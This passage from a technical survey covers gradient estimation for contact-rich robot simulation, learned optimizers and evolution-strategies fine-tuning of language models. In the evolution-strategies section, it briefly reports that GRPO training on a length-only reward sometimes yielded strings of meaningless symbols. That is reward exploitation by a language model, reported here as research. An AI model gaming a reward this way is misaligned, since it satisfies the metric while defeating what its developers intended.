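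These results are consistent if the robots' contacts, though stiff, are gradual enough for samples to land on the steep parts. A stiff spring often produces large gradients, which raise the measured variance and correctly lower the pathwise weight. An edge that an object can slide off doesn't raise the measured variance in this way, so tasks that resemble tennis more than walking still need a test for jumps.

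### Softening the contacts

The way a simulator computes a collision can reverse the sign of the gradient. Suppose a ball starts at height q, moves down at speed 1 without gravity, and bounces back at the same speed. At time T its height is T − q. Starting slightly higher makes it end slightly lower because it reaches the floor later, so the derivative of the final height with respect to q is −1. A simulator with fixed time steps reverses the velocity at the end of a whole step, and a tiny change in q usually leaves the collision in the same step. Raising q then shifts the simulated path upward, and the derivative is +1. The final height drops suddenly only when q increases enough to move the collision to the next step. Shorter steps make these drops smaller and more frequent, but the derivative between them stays at +1.

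*Differentiable Simulation of Hard Contacts with Soft Gradients for Learning and Control* (Paulus, Geist et al., 2025) demonstrates this error and compares two remedies. For an ideal bounce, the simulator can compute the moment of impact and split the time step there. Other simulators model the contact as a stiff spring that pushes overlapping bodies apart. The force is then continuous, so shorter steps do correct the gradient, but using them everywhere is too slow. Paulus and colleagues adapt the step size so that the simulator takes short steps mainly during contact. For a bouncing cube, this cut the gradient error by several orders of magnitude with the same amount of computation.

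An accurate gradient can still be zero. If a shot misses a billiard ball, a small change in the shot doesn't move the ball, so the gradient can't be used to work out how to hit it. Paulus and colleagues add a weak artificial force between separated bodies, but only in the backward pass. The simulated motion stays realistic, and the gradient points toward making contact. This modified gradient is no longer the gradient of the simulated objective, so the user has to check that the objective itself is improving.

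Computing gradients faster doesn't solve this problem either. In *Highly-Efficient Differentiable Simulation for Robotics*, Le Lidec, Montaut and colleagues (2024) differentiate contacts without softening them, in 5 microseconds per step for a robot arm and 95 for a humanoid, at least 100 times as fast as alternatives such as automatic differentiation. Their method classifies each contact as separating, sticking or sliding, then differentiates the equations for that case. The derivative of a separating contact's force is zero, so it gives no information about what would happen if the contact closed.

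Softening the simulated contact gives smoother gradients, but a controller can learn to rely on unrealistically soft ground. *DiffSim2Real* (2024) compared three contact models for a four-legged robot. With hard contacts, training with simulator gradients produced poor foot placement and no robust walking. With soft springs, the robot walked well in simulation, but the gait failed on the real robot. A third model, introduced in *Learning Deployable Locomotion Control via Differentiable Simulation* (2024), keeps the hard-contact equations but switches the contact on gradually, and gaits trained with it worked on a real robot.

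*Agile Robotics* (2024) had already used a different method to train a controller for a real four-legged robot. Its framework splits the simulation into two continuous parts to keep contact discontinuities out of the gradient. It learned a walking controller within minutes from a single simulated robot, and the controller worked on the real robot without further training.

### Short windows with a value function

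Soft contacts don't prevent gradients from exploding over a long simulation. In *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation*, Xu, Makoviychuk and colleagues (2022) measured gradient norms above one million for a humanoid simulated for 1,000 steps with softened contacts. Falls also made the total reward discontinuous, because the simulation ended as soon as the robot fell and the remaining reward was lost.

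Short-horizon actor-critic (SHAC) backpropagates through windows of 32 steps. At the end of each window, a value function estimates the discounted future reward, and the next window continues from the same state. Training therefore covers whole episodes, but no gradient passes through more than one window. The value function is a smooth network, so the predicted reward declines gradually as the robot gets closer to falling instead of dropping suddenly.

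Both the value function and the window length matter. Without the value function, the controller learned nothing useful on any of the four main tasks. Backpropagation through 128-step windows, also without a value function, left the Ant leaning forward and standing still. With the value function, Xu and colleagues tried six window lengths from 4 to 128 steps on the Ant, and 16 and 32 worked best.

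The largest gains came on a humanoid whose legs were driven by 152 simulated muscles. SHAC matched PPO's final reward after about 35 minutes and 1.7 million simulation steps, 17 times faster than PPO and with 382 times fewer steps. After an hour and a half, it had twice the reward of the best conventional method. Xu and colleagues tuned every method and ran each with five random seeds on the same hardware. SHAC's speed advantage was much smaller on simple tasks, and PPO learned faster at the start. SHAC also took about 22 times as long as PPO per simulated step, partly because its backward pass takes about twice as long as its forward pass.

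SHAC may not need the complete gradient within each window. *Accelerating Visual-Policy Learning through Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2025) used a one-line change to block the part of the gradient that passes through the controller's reactions to later observations. With SHAC's settings unchanged, the results over five seeds were comparable to SHAC's.

### Averaging around hard contacts

*Bundled Contact Gradients* (Aditya, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) combined SHAC with the gradual contact model to train a humanoid, which falls more easily than a four-legged robot. The contact model multiplies each contact impulse by 1/(1 + exp(−κd)), where d is the depth of overlap, negative when the bodies are apart. If d is in metres, a foot 1 cm above the ground gets a factor of 0.38 at κ = 50 and 0.05 at κ = 300. A larger κ is more realistic but makes the gradient more sensitive to the exact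 moment of contact.

Controllers trained at a higher, more realistic stiffness κ worked better when moved to MuJoCo, a different simulator. In five tests of each of four motions (running, jumping, fighting and dancing), controllers trained at κ = 50 fell in all 20 runs, those trained at κ = 100 fell in 16, and those trained at κ = 300 never fell. However, ordinary SHAC stalled at a low reward when stiffness was high.

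They average over small variations of each hard contact. When a contact force exceeds 400 newtons, more than the robot's weight, the simulator makes ten copies of the current state. In each copy, it randomly shifts the contacting limb's position by about 1 cm and its velocity by about 2 cm/s. All ten copies run for two control steps with the same motor commands. The simulator then averages their states and continues from the average, and the backward pass averages their derivatives. Because the copies exist only around hard contacts, the rest of the run needs no extra computation. Averaging alters the simulated motion slightly, so the size of the shifts needs tuning.

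Training with bundling reached a reward comparable to PPO's in less time and with less than a tenth as many simulation steps. In MuJoCo, bundling's average position error was 34.1 cm for running, against 42.8 cm for PPO, and 13.5 cm for fighting, against 34.3 cm. The errors for dancing were nearly equal, at 18.5 cm with bundling and 19.0 cm with PPO. PPO had a slightly lower error for jumping, 18.0 cm against 18.6 cm, but its robot kept both feet on the ground. The bundled controllers then performed the motions on a real Unitree G1 humanoid without further training. Aditya and colleagues present these hardware trials as demonstrations and give no error measurements, so the evidence for accuracy comes from simulation.

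Bundling, which averages derivatives over several samples, reduces variance but cannot account for jumps. The derivative of a step function is zero on both sides of the step, so the average is zero too. Bundling therefore needs a continuous contact model, though the model can be steep. For simulators with jumps in unknown places, *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (2026) describes a version that adds a black-box correction to the averaged derivatives. Under its assumptions, this gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient.

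### Choosing among the options

A user can first compute both estimates at several parameter settings, including some where contacts occur, and check whether they agree within the black-box margin of error. In the friction example, 100 samples are enough to expose the problem. The black-box slope is about 0.4 with a standard error of 0.06, while the pathwise slope is usually 0 with no apparent error.

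If the pathwise and black-box estimates agree and the pathwise one has lower variance throughout, the pathwise gradient is enough. If its variance is high at some steps and low at others, weighting the two estimates separately at each step works better, and this adds little computation when many simulations already run in parallel. If the estimates disagree by more than the margin of error, it is better to add a jump test or use the black-box estimate alone. When the simulator is closed, only the black-box estimate is available.

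For long robot tasks in a simulator the user can modify, SHAC with gradual contacts is a good starting point. The next step is to increase the contact stiffness until the controller also works in a second, more realistic simulator. If training stalls before then, bundling is worth the extra computation, unless hard contacts are so frequent that simulating the copies would take longer than training with PPO.

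## Training a learned optimizer over thousands of steps

A training run is an unroll that often lasts thousands of steps. Tuning a learned optimizer means working out how each of its parameters affects the outcome of the whole run.

Most developers train neural networks with Adam or a similar optimizer. Adam is a hand-designed rule that keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and sets the update by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. A learned optimizer replaces this rule with a small neural network, which typically takes in a weight's value, its gradient and several running averages, and outputs a change to the weight. The same network handles every weight, so it can be applied to models of any size.

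In the inner loop, the learned optimizer trains a model. The outer loop adjusts the optimizer's own parameters to lower the model's loss across many training tasks. Program search can also find update rules, such as Lion, but a learned optimizer has continuous parameters, so the outer loop can follow a meta-gradient or an estimate of one.

### Why meta-gradients explode

Metz, Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers*, work through the simplest case, in which the outer loop learns only the step size θ of gradient descent. After T steps, the meta-gradient is

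dℓ/dθ = −g(T) · Σ (I − θH(T−1)) ⋯ (I − θH(i+1)) g(i), summed over i from 0 to T−1,

where g(i) is the gradient of the inner loss at step i and H(i) is the matrix of its second derivatives. For a single step, this is just −g(1)·g(0). If two successive gradients point the same way, a larger step would have lowered the loss further.

In longer runs, the effect of an early step is multiplied by the Jacobian of each later training step, I − θH, where θ is the step size and H is the Hessian, which measures the loss's curvature. Where the loss curves downward, this factor exceeds 1. For example, a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of −10 give a factor of 1.1. The factor also exceeds 1 in magnitude when the step size is too large for an upward curve. With the same step size, a curvature of 210 gives a factor of −1.1.

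The outer objective can become nearly discontinuous even when the inner problem has only one variable. The inner loss (w − 4)(w − 3)w² has one minimum at 0 and a lower one near 3.6. Metz and colleagues started at w = −1.2 and used momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. With little momentum, w settled at 0, but with more it crossed to the lower minimum. The longer the runs, the more abruptly the final loss changed around the momentum values that separate these outcomes.

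A small network trained with Adam for 40 steps showed similar sensitivity. The runs used 100 step sizes between 0.1469 and 0.1484, a range of about 1%, with all randomness fixed. They stayed close together at first but ended in very different networks.

Short truncations prevented the explosion but biased the result. In runs of 10,000 steps, they lowered Adam's step size from a nearly optimal starting value of 0.001. The early pieces of a run gave strong signals to raise the step size, but the far more numerous later pieces gave weak signals to lower it.

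Metz and colleagues therefore smoothed the outer objective and weighted the pathwise and black-box estimates by their inverse variances, as in PIPPS. Early in outer training, the pathwise estimate had about 100,000 times less variance than the black-box one. Later it had about 10²⁰ times more, so the weighting almost eliminated the pathwise estimate. They also started with pieces of 50 steps, which take less computation and are good enough at the start, and lengthened them to 10,000 steps over 5,000 outer updates.

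The method was tested on a learned optimizer with about 1,000 parameters, which trained image classifiers with 20,000 weights for 10,000 steps. The baseline was Adam, with eight settings of the optimizer and its schedule tuned using about 100,000 training runs. The learned optimizer reached a lower average loss than Adam on most of 100 new tasks and was faster in wall-clock time. These tasks had new image classes but used the same classifier architecture as in training. The combined estimate was more stable than either estimate alone. Outer training converged poorly when the pieces were fixed at 10 or 100 steps.

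### Persistent evolution strategies

ES can avoid both explosion and truncation bias if every perturbed optimizer trains a model to the end, but then the outer loop gets only one update per complete run. Applying ES separately to each short piece of the run allows more updates. However, it brings back the bias because every perturbed copy starts the piece from the same state, so the scores measure only a perturbation's effect within that piece.

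*Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies* (Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein, 2021) fixed this with a method called PES, which maintains a population of training runs called particles. At the start of each piece, every particle draws a new perturbation of the learned optimizer and adds it to its own running total. It then continues training its model from where the last piece ended. To estimate the meta-gradient, PES multiplies each particle's loss from the piece by its running total of perturbations, instead of by the latest perturbation alone.

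To see why this removes the bias, suppose that each of the m pieces has its own copy of the optimizer's parameters, θ₁ to θₘ. All the copies have the same value, so the derivative with respect to θ is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the copies. ES can estimate each of these by perturbing copy τ by σε_τ and multiplying the total loss by ε_τ/σ. Adding the estimates gives

(1/σ) E[(ε₁ + … + εₘ)(L₁ + … + Lₘ)],

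where L_t is the loss from piece t. A perturbation cannot affect a loss that came before it, so every product of a loss with a later perturbation averages zero. What remains is

(1/σ) E[ξ₁L₁ + … + ξₘLₘ], with ξ_t = ε₁ + … + ε_t.

Each term is available as soon as its piece ends, so the outer loop can use it immediately.

Suppose a run has two pieces with losses L₁ = θ₁ and L₂ = θ₂ − 3θ₁, where θ₁ and θ₂ are the same parameter as used in the first and second pieces. The true derivative with respect to that parameter is 1 + 1 − 3 = −1. Truncated ES measures only the effects within each piece, so it misses the −3 and gets 1 + 1 = +2, which has the wrong sign. PES multiplies L₂ by the sum of both perturbations, ε₁ + ε₂, which yields 1 − 3 = −2 on average. Adding the 1 from the first piece gives the correct −1.

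Cutting a 2,000-step run every 50 steps produces 40 updates instead of one, with the same number of inner steps. Each of the 40 estimates covers only one piece's loss, so it contains less information than an estimate from the whole run, but the learned optimizer can improve during the run.

These updates also make the estimate slightly out of date, because a particle's model reflects earlier versions of the learned optimizer. Vicol and colleagues recommend small outer steps to limit this error. When the parameters are held fixed, PES is unbiased for an objective smoothed by separate perturbations in each piece, and for quadratic losses it is also unbiased for the original objective.

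The running total can add variance. After 40 pieces, its standard deviation is √40, or about 6.3, times that of a single perturbation. The effect depends on how the pieces' gradients relate to one another. Suppose no piece affects a later one and the losses are linear in a large number of parameters. If the 40 gradients are perpendicular and equal in length, PES has about 20 times the variance of ES on the whole run. If they are identical, PES has about half the variance of ES, because the new perturbations test more directions.

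Vicol and colleagues measured the variance on a small recurrent network reading 10,000 characters of text. As they cut the sequence into more pieces, the variance fell at first and then rose in proportion to the number of pieces. Adding the pathwise gradient of the latest piece, which requires a differentiable computation, reduced the variance by a factor of 10 to 100.

Two variants from 2023, noise-reuse ES and ES-Single, keep each particle's perturbation the same for the whole run. The multiplier no longer grows, so in the perpendicular case above their variance is the same as for ES on the whole run, about a twentieth of the variance of PES. But they lose the benefit of new perturbations when the gradients of the pieces point in the same direction.

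Vicol and colleagues tested PES by training a learned optimizer on runs of 1,000 steps, split into four-step segments. PES reached lower losses than truncated ES, and its results varied less across starting parameters. On a simulated swimming robot, PES with partial episodes matched ES with full episodes while using slightly fewer simulation steps, and truncated ES failed. Vicol and colleagues also used PES to tune a step-size schedule directly for classification accuracy, which has no useful gradient because it changes only when a predicted class changes.

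### VeLO, Celo2 and ELO

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) relied on scale instead. It applied ES to complete training runs and scored each run by its final loss. Outer training took about four weeks on 1,000 to 4,000 of Google's TPU chips, using about 4,000 TPU-months in total. The tasks ranged from image classifiers to language models, and each update combined estimates from 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

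VeLO has two levels. For each weight matrix, a recurrent network takes summary statistics as input and generates the parameters of tiny networks, which update the individual weights. The recurrent network has 512 units and therefore more than a million parameters. Perturbing this many parameters adds noise to every ES estimate, which helps explain the large batches.

On a benchmark of 83 small tasks, Metz and colleagues compared VeLO with Adam after tuning Adam's step size for each task. VeLO needed no tuning and took fewer steps to reach the same loss on every task. Adam needed more than four times as many steps on about half the tasks, and more than 16 times as many on 14%. VeLO also usually beat a more flexible relative of Adam that was tuned with 1,000 trials per task.

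Scoring only the final loss produced lower final losses than scoring the average, but the loss sometimes stopped falling or even rose partway through a run. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) points out that VeLO must be given the total number of training steps in advance, so a user who hasn't decided when to stop can't simply leave it running, as they could with a constant step size.

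VeLO failed to generalize to tasks with more than 600 million parameters, according to *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026). The paper's own learned optimizer, also called Celo2, has a network of only a few hundred parameters. Its outer training took 4.5 hours on a single graphics processor, using four image-classification tasks with images of 8 by 8 pixels. The training used PES, with runs of 100 to 2,000 steps split into pieces of 50 steps.

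Celo2 learns less of the training procedure than VeLO. The user chooses the step size and its schedule, so the network only has to learn how to combine the gradient information. Celo2 also rescales the network's output to a standard size so that a change of task doesn't make the updates far too large or small. Outer training randomly rescales the models' weights by factors from 0.001 to 1,000 to expose the network to a wider range of gradients. In tests of a simplified version on a 30-million-parameter language model, the loss was 3.81 with both features, 3.96 without output rescaling and 4.42 without weight rescaling.

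Moudgil and colleagues then used Celo2 to train a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, about a million times as large as the models in its outer training. Celo2 stayed stable and reached a lower loss than VeLO and a tuned AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. On an image model, it remained stable for 50,000 steps, 25 times as long as the longest run in its outer training.

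Some of this success comes from hand-designed parts. Celo2 uses Adam for some parameters and borrows a step from Muon, a recent hand-designed optimizer. Muon takes a running average of the gradients for each weight matrix and orthogonalizes it, so that the update has roughly equal strength in all directions. Celo2 orthogonalizes its network's output instead. Moudgil and colleagues compared Muon with a version of Celo2 that differed only in what it orthogonalized. On a 124-million-parameter language model, the losses were 3.3564 for Muon and 3.3559 for Celo2, so the learned network did about as well as a running average at this size. Orthogonalization also made each Celo2 training step take about 1.3 times as long as a step with Adam.

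Celo2's outer training focused too heavily on the early steps of a run. Half of its runs lasted fewer than about 450 steps, because their lengths were drawn on a logarithmic scale, and every run began with a new model. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (Huang, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called ELO, which saves the model from the point in a run where the loss was lowest and starts 80% of later runs from a saved state. ELO also saves the running totals of the perturbations, so PES remains unbiased under the same conditions.

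This exposes the learned optimizer to harder situations before it can handle them, and doing this alone made outer training unstable. ELO therefore first trains the learned optimizer to imitate an expert optimizer. It blends the expert's updates with the learned optimizer's and gradually shifts the weight to the latter. By the end, the learned optimizer trains only on the task loss and can improve on the expert.

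ELO improved results most for a simple learned optimizer without Celo2's additions. A vision transformer trained with this optimizer reached 32.1% accuracy on the ImageNet image-recognition benchmark when the optimizer had ordinary outer training, and 75.2% when it was trained with ELO. With Celo2's architecture, ELO raised accuracy from 75.9% to 76.4%, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. Outer training took less than seven hours on one H100 graphics processor.

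Huang and colleagues also compared the ELO version of Celo2 with Muon, which had served as its expert. The ELO version reached a lower loss than Muon on GPT-2 language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters. Muon did better at 1.3 billion parameters, although the ELO version still beat AdamW and the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their learned optimizers generalize less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. They expect larger tasks in outer training to help, but have not tested this.

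### Making training smooth enough to differentiate

In *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, Yom (2026) argues that gradients are fundamentally unsuited to producing systems that learn, because learning takes too many steps. Yom's example is a chaotic map with two parameters. As the number of steps grows, the black-box estimate slowly approaches the correct gradient, while the pathwise estimate diverges.

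Every step of that map stretches small differences, so the pathwise gradient was bound to perform poorly. A training run doesn't have to do this, because its designer can change the model and training settings.

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) did this with REPLAY, an algorithm that reduces the memory needed by saving only a few of the intermediate sets of weights and rerunning parts of the training to recover the rest. With a branching factor of 10, a 1,000-step run needs on the order of 30 saved states instead of 1,000, and about four times the training computation. The reruns must reproduce the original run exactly, so REPLAY fixes the order of the data and all other randomness.

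The resulting meta-gradients were exact, but for standard training recipes they were often infinite and generally unhelpful for optimization. Engstrom and colleagues therefore looked for recipes that are "metasmooth", meaning that the trained model responds steadily as a setting changes. Their test trains the model three times: with the original setting, with a small change, and with twice that change. For each weight, it checks whether the second half of the change moved the weight in the same direction as the first half.

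Suppose one weight goes from 1.0 to 1.2 to 1.4 and another from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.1. The first keeps moving the same way and scores +1, while the second reverses and scores −1. The test averages these scores in proportion to each weight's net change, 0.4 and 0.1, which gives (0.4 − 0.1)/0.5 = 0.6. A perfectly consistent response scores 1.

The test was applied to an image classifier, with the pixels of 1,000 training images as the settings. Training became smoother with wider networks, smaller final outputs, and normalization before each activation function instead of after it, and these changes reduced accuracy only slightly. Following the meta-gradient changed the validation loss much more when training was metasmooth, so the score also predicted how well the meta-gradient worked.

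The method did best with many settings. To choose training data, Engstrom and colleagues estimated how slightly increasing each example's weight at one training step would affect the final loss. They then added or removed a copy of randomly selected examples according to the sign of that estimate. For a 2-billion-parameter language model, they adjusted the counts of 270,679 examples this way. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was 41.2% with all the data, 41.8% with an earlier selection method, and 42.5% with theirs. On a benchmark for selecting image and text data, their lead over the previous best method was about as large as that method's lead over random selection.

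When Engstrom and colleagues tuned a step-size schedule instead, the result only matched a grid search. Grid search is practical for so few settings, but it is impossible for 270,679, where an ES estimate would also be very noisy.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) also used meta-gradients to produce a new reinforcement-learning algorithm, by training a network that determines how agents update themselves from experience. It truncated backpropagation to a sliding window of 20 updates instead of differentiating through an agent's whole training.

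*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026) reports that the resulting rule scored 13.86 on Atari games, higher than any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is an average over the middle half of the results, on a scale where 1 is human performance. Because the rule was trained on Atari games, its success on other benchmarks, including the dungeon game NetHack, is better evidence that it generalizes. A second version, trained on a more varied set of environments, did better still. Despite their truncation bias, the 20-update windows evidently provided enough information to find a strong rule, but longer windows might have led to a better one.

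The choice between PES and meta-gradients depends largely on the number of settings and how much of the training recipe the user can change. PES suits a learned optimizer with a few hundred parameters, especially because an untrained one makes erratic updates that are hard to keep smooth. With thousands of settings or more, making the training metasmooth is worth trying first. Testing a recipe for metasmoothness takes only three training runs, so a user can compare several recipes on a small model before computing any meta-gradients.

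## Training language models with evolution strategies

Backpropagation can train a language model to predict text because the loss has an exact gradient with respect to the weights. Later training often rewards the model only for a correct final answer. This reward has no direct gradient, so developers usually estimate one with reinforcement learning. Since 2025, several research groups have used evolution strategies (ES) instead and found that about 30 perturbed copies can be enough for a model with billions of parameters.

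### From a right-or-wrong answer to a gradient

A language model answers a question one token at a time, picking each token at random according to the probabilities it computes for all possible next tokens. A checking program then compares the final answer with the correct one and returns a reward of 1 or 0. Backpropagation cannot pass through the random picks or the checker. A tiny change in the weights usually leaves every token the same, and when it does change one, the reward can jump.

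The probability of a correct answer, however, changes smoothly with the weights. Reinforcement learning estimates the gradient of this probability from sampled responses:

∇E[r(y)] = E[r(y) ∇ log π(y)],

where y is a response, r(y) its reward and π(y) the probability that the model produces it. The logarithm of π(y) is a sum over the tokens in the response, and backpropagation can differentiate each term.

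Suppose a model has one parameter θ and two possible answers, and gives the correct one with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At p = 0.2, the slope of p with respect to θ is p(1 − p) = 0.16. On average, one sample in five is correct and earns a reward of 1, and for these samples the derivative of log p is 1 − p = 0.8. The other samples earn 0. The expected value of the reward times the derivative of the sampled answer's log-probability is therefore 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which equals the exact slope and doesn't require differentiating the checker that assigns the rewards.

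PPO reduces the noise in this estimate by comparing each reward with the prediction of a value function. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), now a standard method for training models to reason, needs no value function. It samples a group of responses to the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*). If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one gets +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct responses and lowers the probability of those in the wrong ones. A clipping rule from PPO removes the incentive to change a token's probability too much at once. If all eight responses earn the same reward, the group provides no signal.

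GRPO therefore treats the sampling and the checker as a black box but still backpropagates through the network, while ES treats the network as part of the black box too. When ES beats GRPO, it is beating a method that also relies on noisy gradient estimates. Beating backpropagation on next-token prediction would be much harder, because the gradient there is exact for each batch of data.

### Thirty copies of a seven-billion-parameter model

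Earlier ES experiments used populations of 10,000 or more for networks with a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of models with up to 14 billion parameters. Its main experiments used a population of only 30.

Their program adds random noise to the weights one layer at a time, scores the perturbed model on a batch of problems, and then regenerates the same noise from its random seed to subtract it. This takes little more memory than running the model. After scoring all 30 copies, the program converts each reward to a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the population's mean. It then moves the weights by

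α · (z₁ε₁ + … + z_Nε_N)/N,

where ε_i is the noise in copy i, N is the population size and α is the step size.

The main test was Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 43 from 3, 5 and 8 with 8 × 5 + 3. ES trained on 200 problems for 500 updates, using 3 million answers in total, and the reinforcement-learning methods used the same number of answers. For ES, sigma was 0.001 and α was 0.0005 on every model. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 other test problems that each model solved.

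| Model | Before training | PPO | Best GRPO variant | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 31.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 43.8 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 57.5 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.9 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 47.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES scored highest on all seven models, but the GRPO scores depended heavily on the implementation. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, one implementation of GRPO reached at most 14.8%, and a second reached 27.8%, or 31.0% with a modified version of the algorithm. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the first reached 54.2% and the second 57.5%. Qiu and colleagues tried four combinations of settings for PPO and the first GRPO implementation on each model, but ran the second with standard settings, so more tuning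 might have narrowed the gap with ES.

ES scored about as well as reinforcement learning on established mathematics benchmarks. Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with ES and compared three checkpoints with published models trained by PPO or GRPO variants. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the original model scored 53.0%, the ES checkpoints scored 76.6% to 80.6%, and the published models scored 78.0% to 80.6%. The published models differed in training data and methods, so this comparison shows only that ES can reach the same range.

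Qiu and colleagues also trained a model to give short answers, with a reward that depended only on length. GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols when the reward included no penalty, or a very small one, for departing from the original model. Larger penalties prevented this. ES produced no such strings, even without a penalty. Across four runs, the standard deviation of GRPO's reward was 15.5 times that of ES. They suggest that ES is harder to exploit because it optimizes the average reward across a neighbourhood of weights, and the weights near a degenerate solution rarely score well. The training set had only two questions, however, so the experiment is weak evidence about reward exploitation in general.

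### Making each copy cheaper

A graphics processor runs a language model efficiently when it can multiply many inputs by the same weight matrix. Ordinary ES prevents this because every copy of the model has different weights, so the processor has to load each matrix for a single multiplication. Sarkar and colleagues solved this problem with a version of ES called EGGROLL.

EGGROLL builds the noise for an m × n weight matrix from two thin matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows. Each has r columns, and the noise is E = ABᵀ/√r. With r = 1, the noise for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix requires 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. If M is the shared weight matrix and u is the input to a layer, the perturbed output is

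u(M + σE)ᵀ = uMᵀ + (σ/√r)(uB)Aᵀ.

The processor can compute the first term for all copies in one large multiplication, and the second term adds only a little work per copy. For billion-parameter models with large populations, Sarkar and colleagues measured a roughly hundredfold speed-up over ordinary ES, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model without perturbations.

The restriction on the noise does little harm to the update. Each copy's noise matrix has rank r, but the update adds the noise of all N copies, so its rank can be as high as Nr. Sarkar and colleagues prove that the gap between EGGROLL's average update and that of ordinary ES shrinks in proportion to 1/r. Even at r = 1, the gap disappears as the number of parameters grows, provided that the objective is smooth enough locally and sigma is small enough.

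Most of the comparisons between EGGROLL and GRPO used RWKV, a recurrent language model. A transformer's memory use grows with the length of the text, while RWKV's stays constant, which leaves more room for copies. On Countdown, with a 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV model and equal time on one GPU, EGGROLL reached 35% accuracy and GRPO 23%. EGGROLL generated 1,024 answers at once and made 618 updates, while GRPO could fit only 64 answers at once and made 915 updates. If each update used one such batch, EGGROLL learned from about 11 times as many answers. Its advantage in this test may therefore come from producing answers faster rather than from learning more from each one.

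EGGROLL also beat GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, with a 7-billion-parameter RWKV model. The two performed similarly on Qwen transformers. Sarkar and colleagues therefore call EGGROLL "competitive with GRPO" in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference.

GRPO did not fit in memory with a 14-billion-parameter RWKV model because its optimizer, Adam, stores extra numbers for every weight. EGGROLL trained the model on 32 GPUs for 12 hours and raised the model's score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 7% to 33%. On HMMT, a harder competition, the score rose only from 11% to 13%.

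### An integer-only model trained from scratch

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL for pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. They built a small recurrent network whose weights and calculations use only 8-bit integers. It has no activation functions, and its only nonlinearity comes from clipping results to the 8-bit range. Such a network has no useful ordinary gradient, although developers can train other low-precision models by backpropagation with approximate gradients.

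The network had six layers with 256 units each and predicted text one character at a time. With the largest population, 1,048,576 copies, its test loss was 3.40 bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions. A transformer with the same number of layers and units, trained by backpropagation on batches of the same size, had a loss of 3.58.

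The ES-trained network outperformed a backpropagated transformer on a differentiable loss, but the two networks also differed in architecture and number format. The transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers normally use Adam or a similar optimizer for transformers. The result shows that ES can pretrain a network that ordinary backpropagation cannot, but it doesn't show that ES would train the transformer better than backpropagation does.

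ES also used far more computation. Training with the largest population took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as training the transformer. If each copy reads one of the 16 text sequences in a batch, 65,536 copies share each sequence. Backpropagation takes about as much work as three forward passes, so for networks of similar size, ES performs roughly 20,000 times as many operations. The ratio of GPU-hours is much smaller, probably mainly because GPUs process 8-bit integers faster than 32-bit numbers and because a small transformer reading 16 sequences leaves much of a GPU idle.

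A developer with little data and plenty of processors might accept this trade-off. Frontier models already use enormous amounts of computation, so a factor of 180 would be prohibitive for them. Smaller populations would reduce that factor, but a population of two did much worse than the large ones in this experiment.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

For fine-tuning, the puzzle is the opposite. An update built from 30 random directions in a space of 7 billion dimensions is almost entirely noise, as expected. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer et al., 2026) calculates how much of the update is noise.

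Each perturbation has a part along the gradient and a part perpendicular to it. The part along the gradient is a single standard normal number, u_i. If the reward is locally linear, copies with a larger u_i score higher, and the z-score of copy i is u_i. The average of z_iu_i is then the average of u_i², which is 1, so the update moves an average distance of α along the gradient, regardless of population size.

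The perpendicular parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel. With d parameters, their combined length is about

α√((d − 1)/N).

For d = 7 billion and N = 30, this is about 15,000α, so the model moves about 15,000 units in directions unrelated to the gradient for every unit it moves towards better performance.

Whether this does any harm depends on the curvature of the reward. Dailey and colleagues find that the expected improvement from one update is the gain along the gradient minus a penalty of

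α²/(2N) × (the sum of the curvatures in all directions).

As in the argument about effective dimension, the noise reduces the improvement only slightly if most directions are nearly flat. The formula also shows how large a population is worthwhile. Suppose the gain is 1 and the penalty with a single copy is 3. The expected improvement is then zero with 3 copies, 0.7 with 10, 0.9 with 30, and 0.99 with 300. Going from 30 to 300 copies takes ten times as much computation for a 10% larger improvement.

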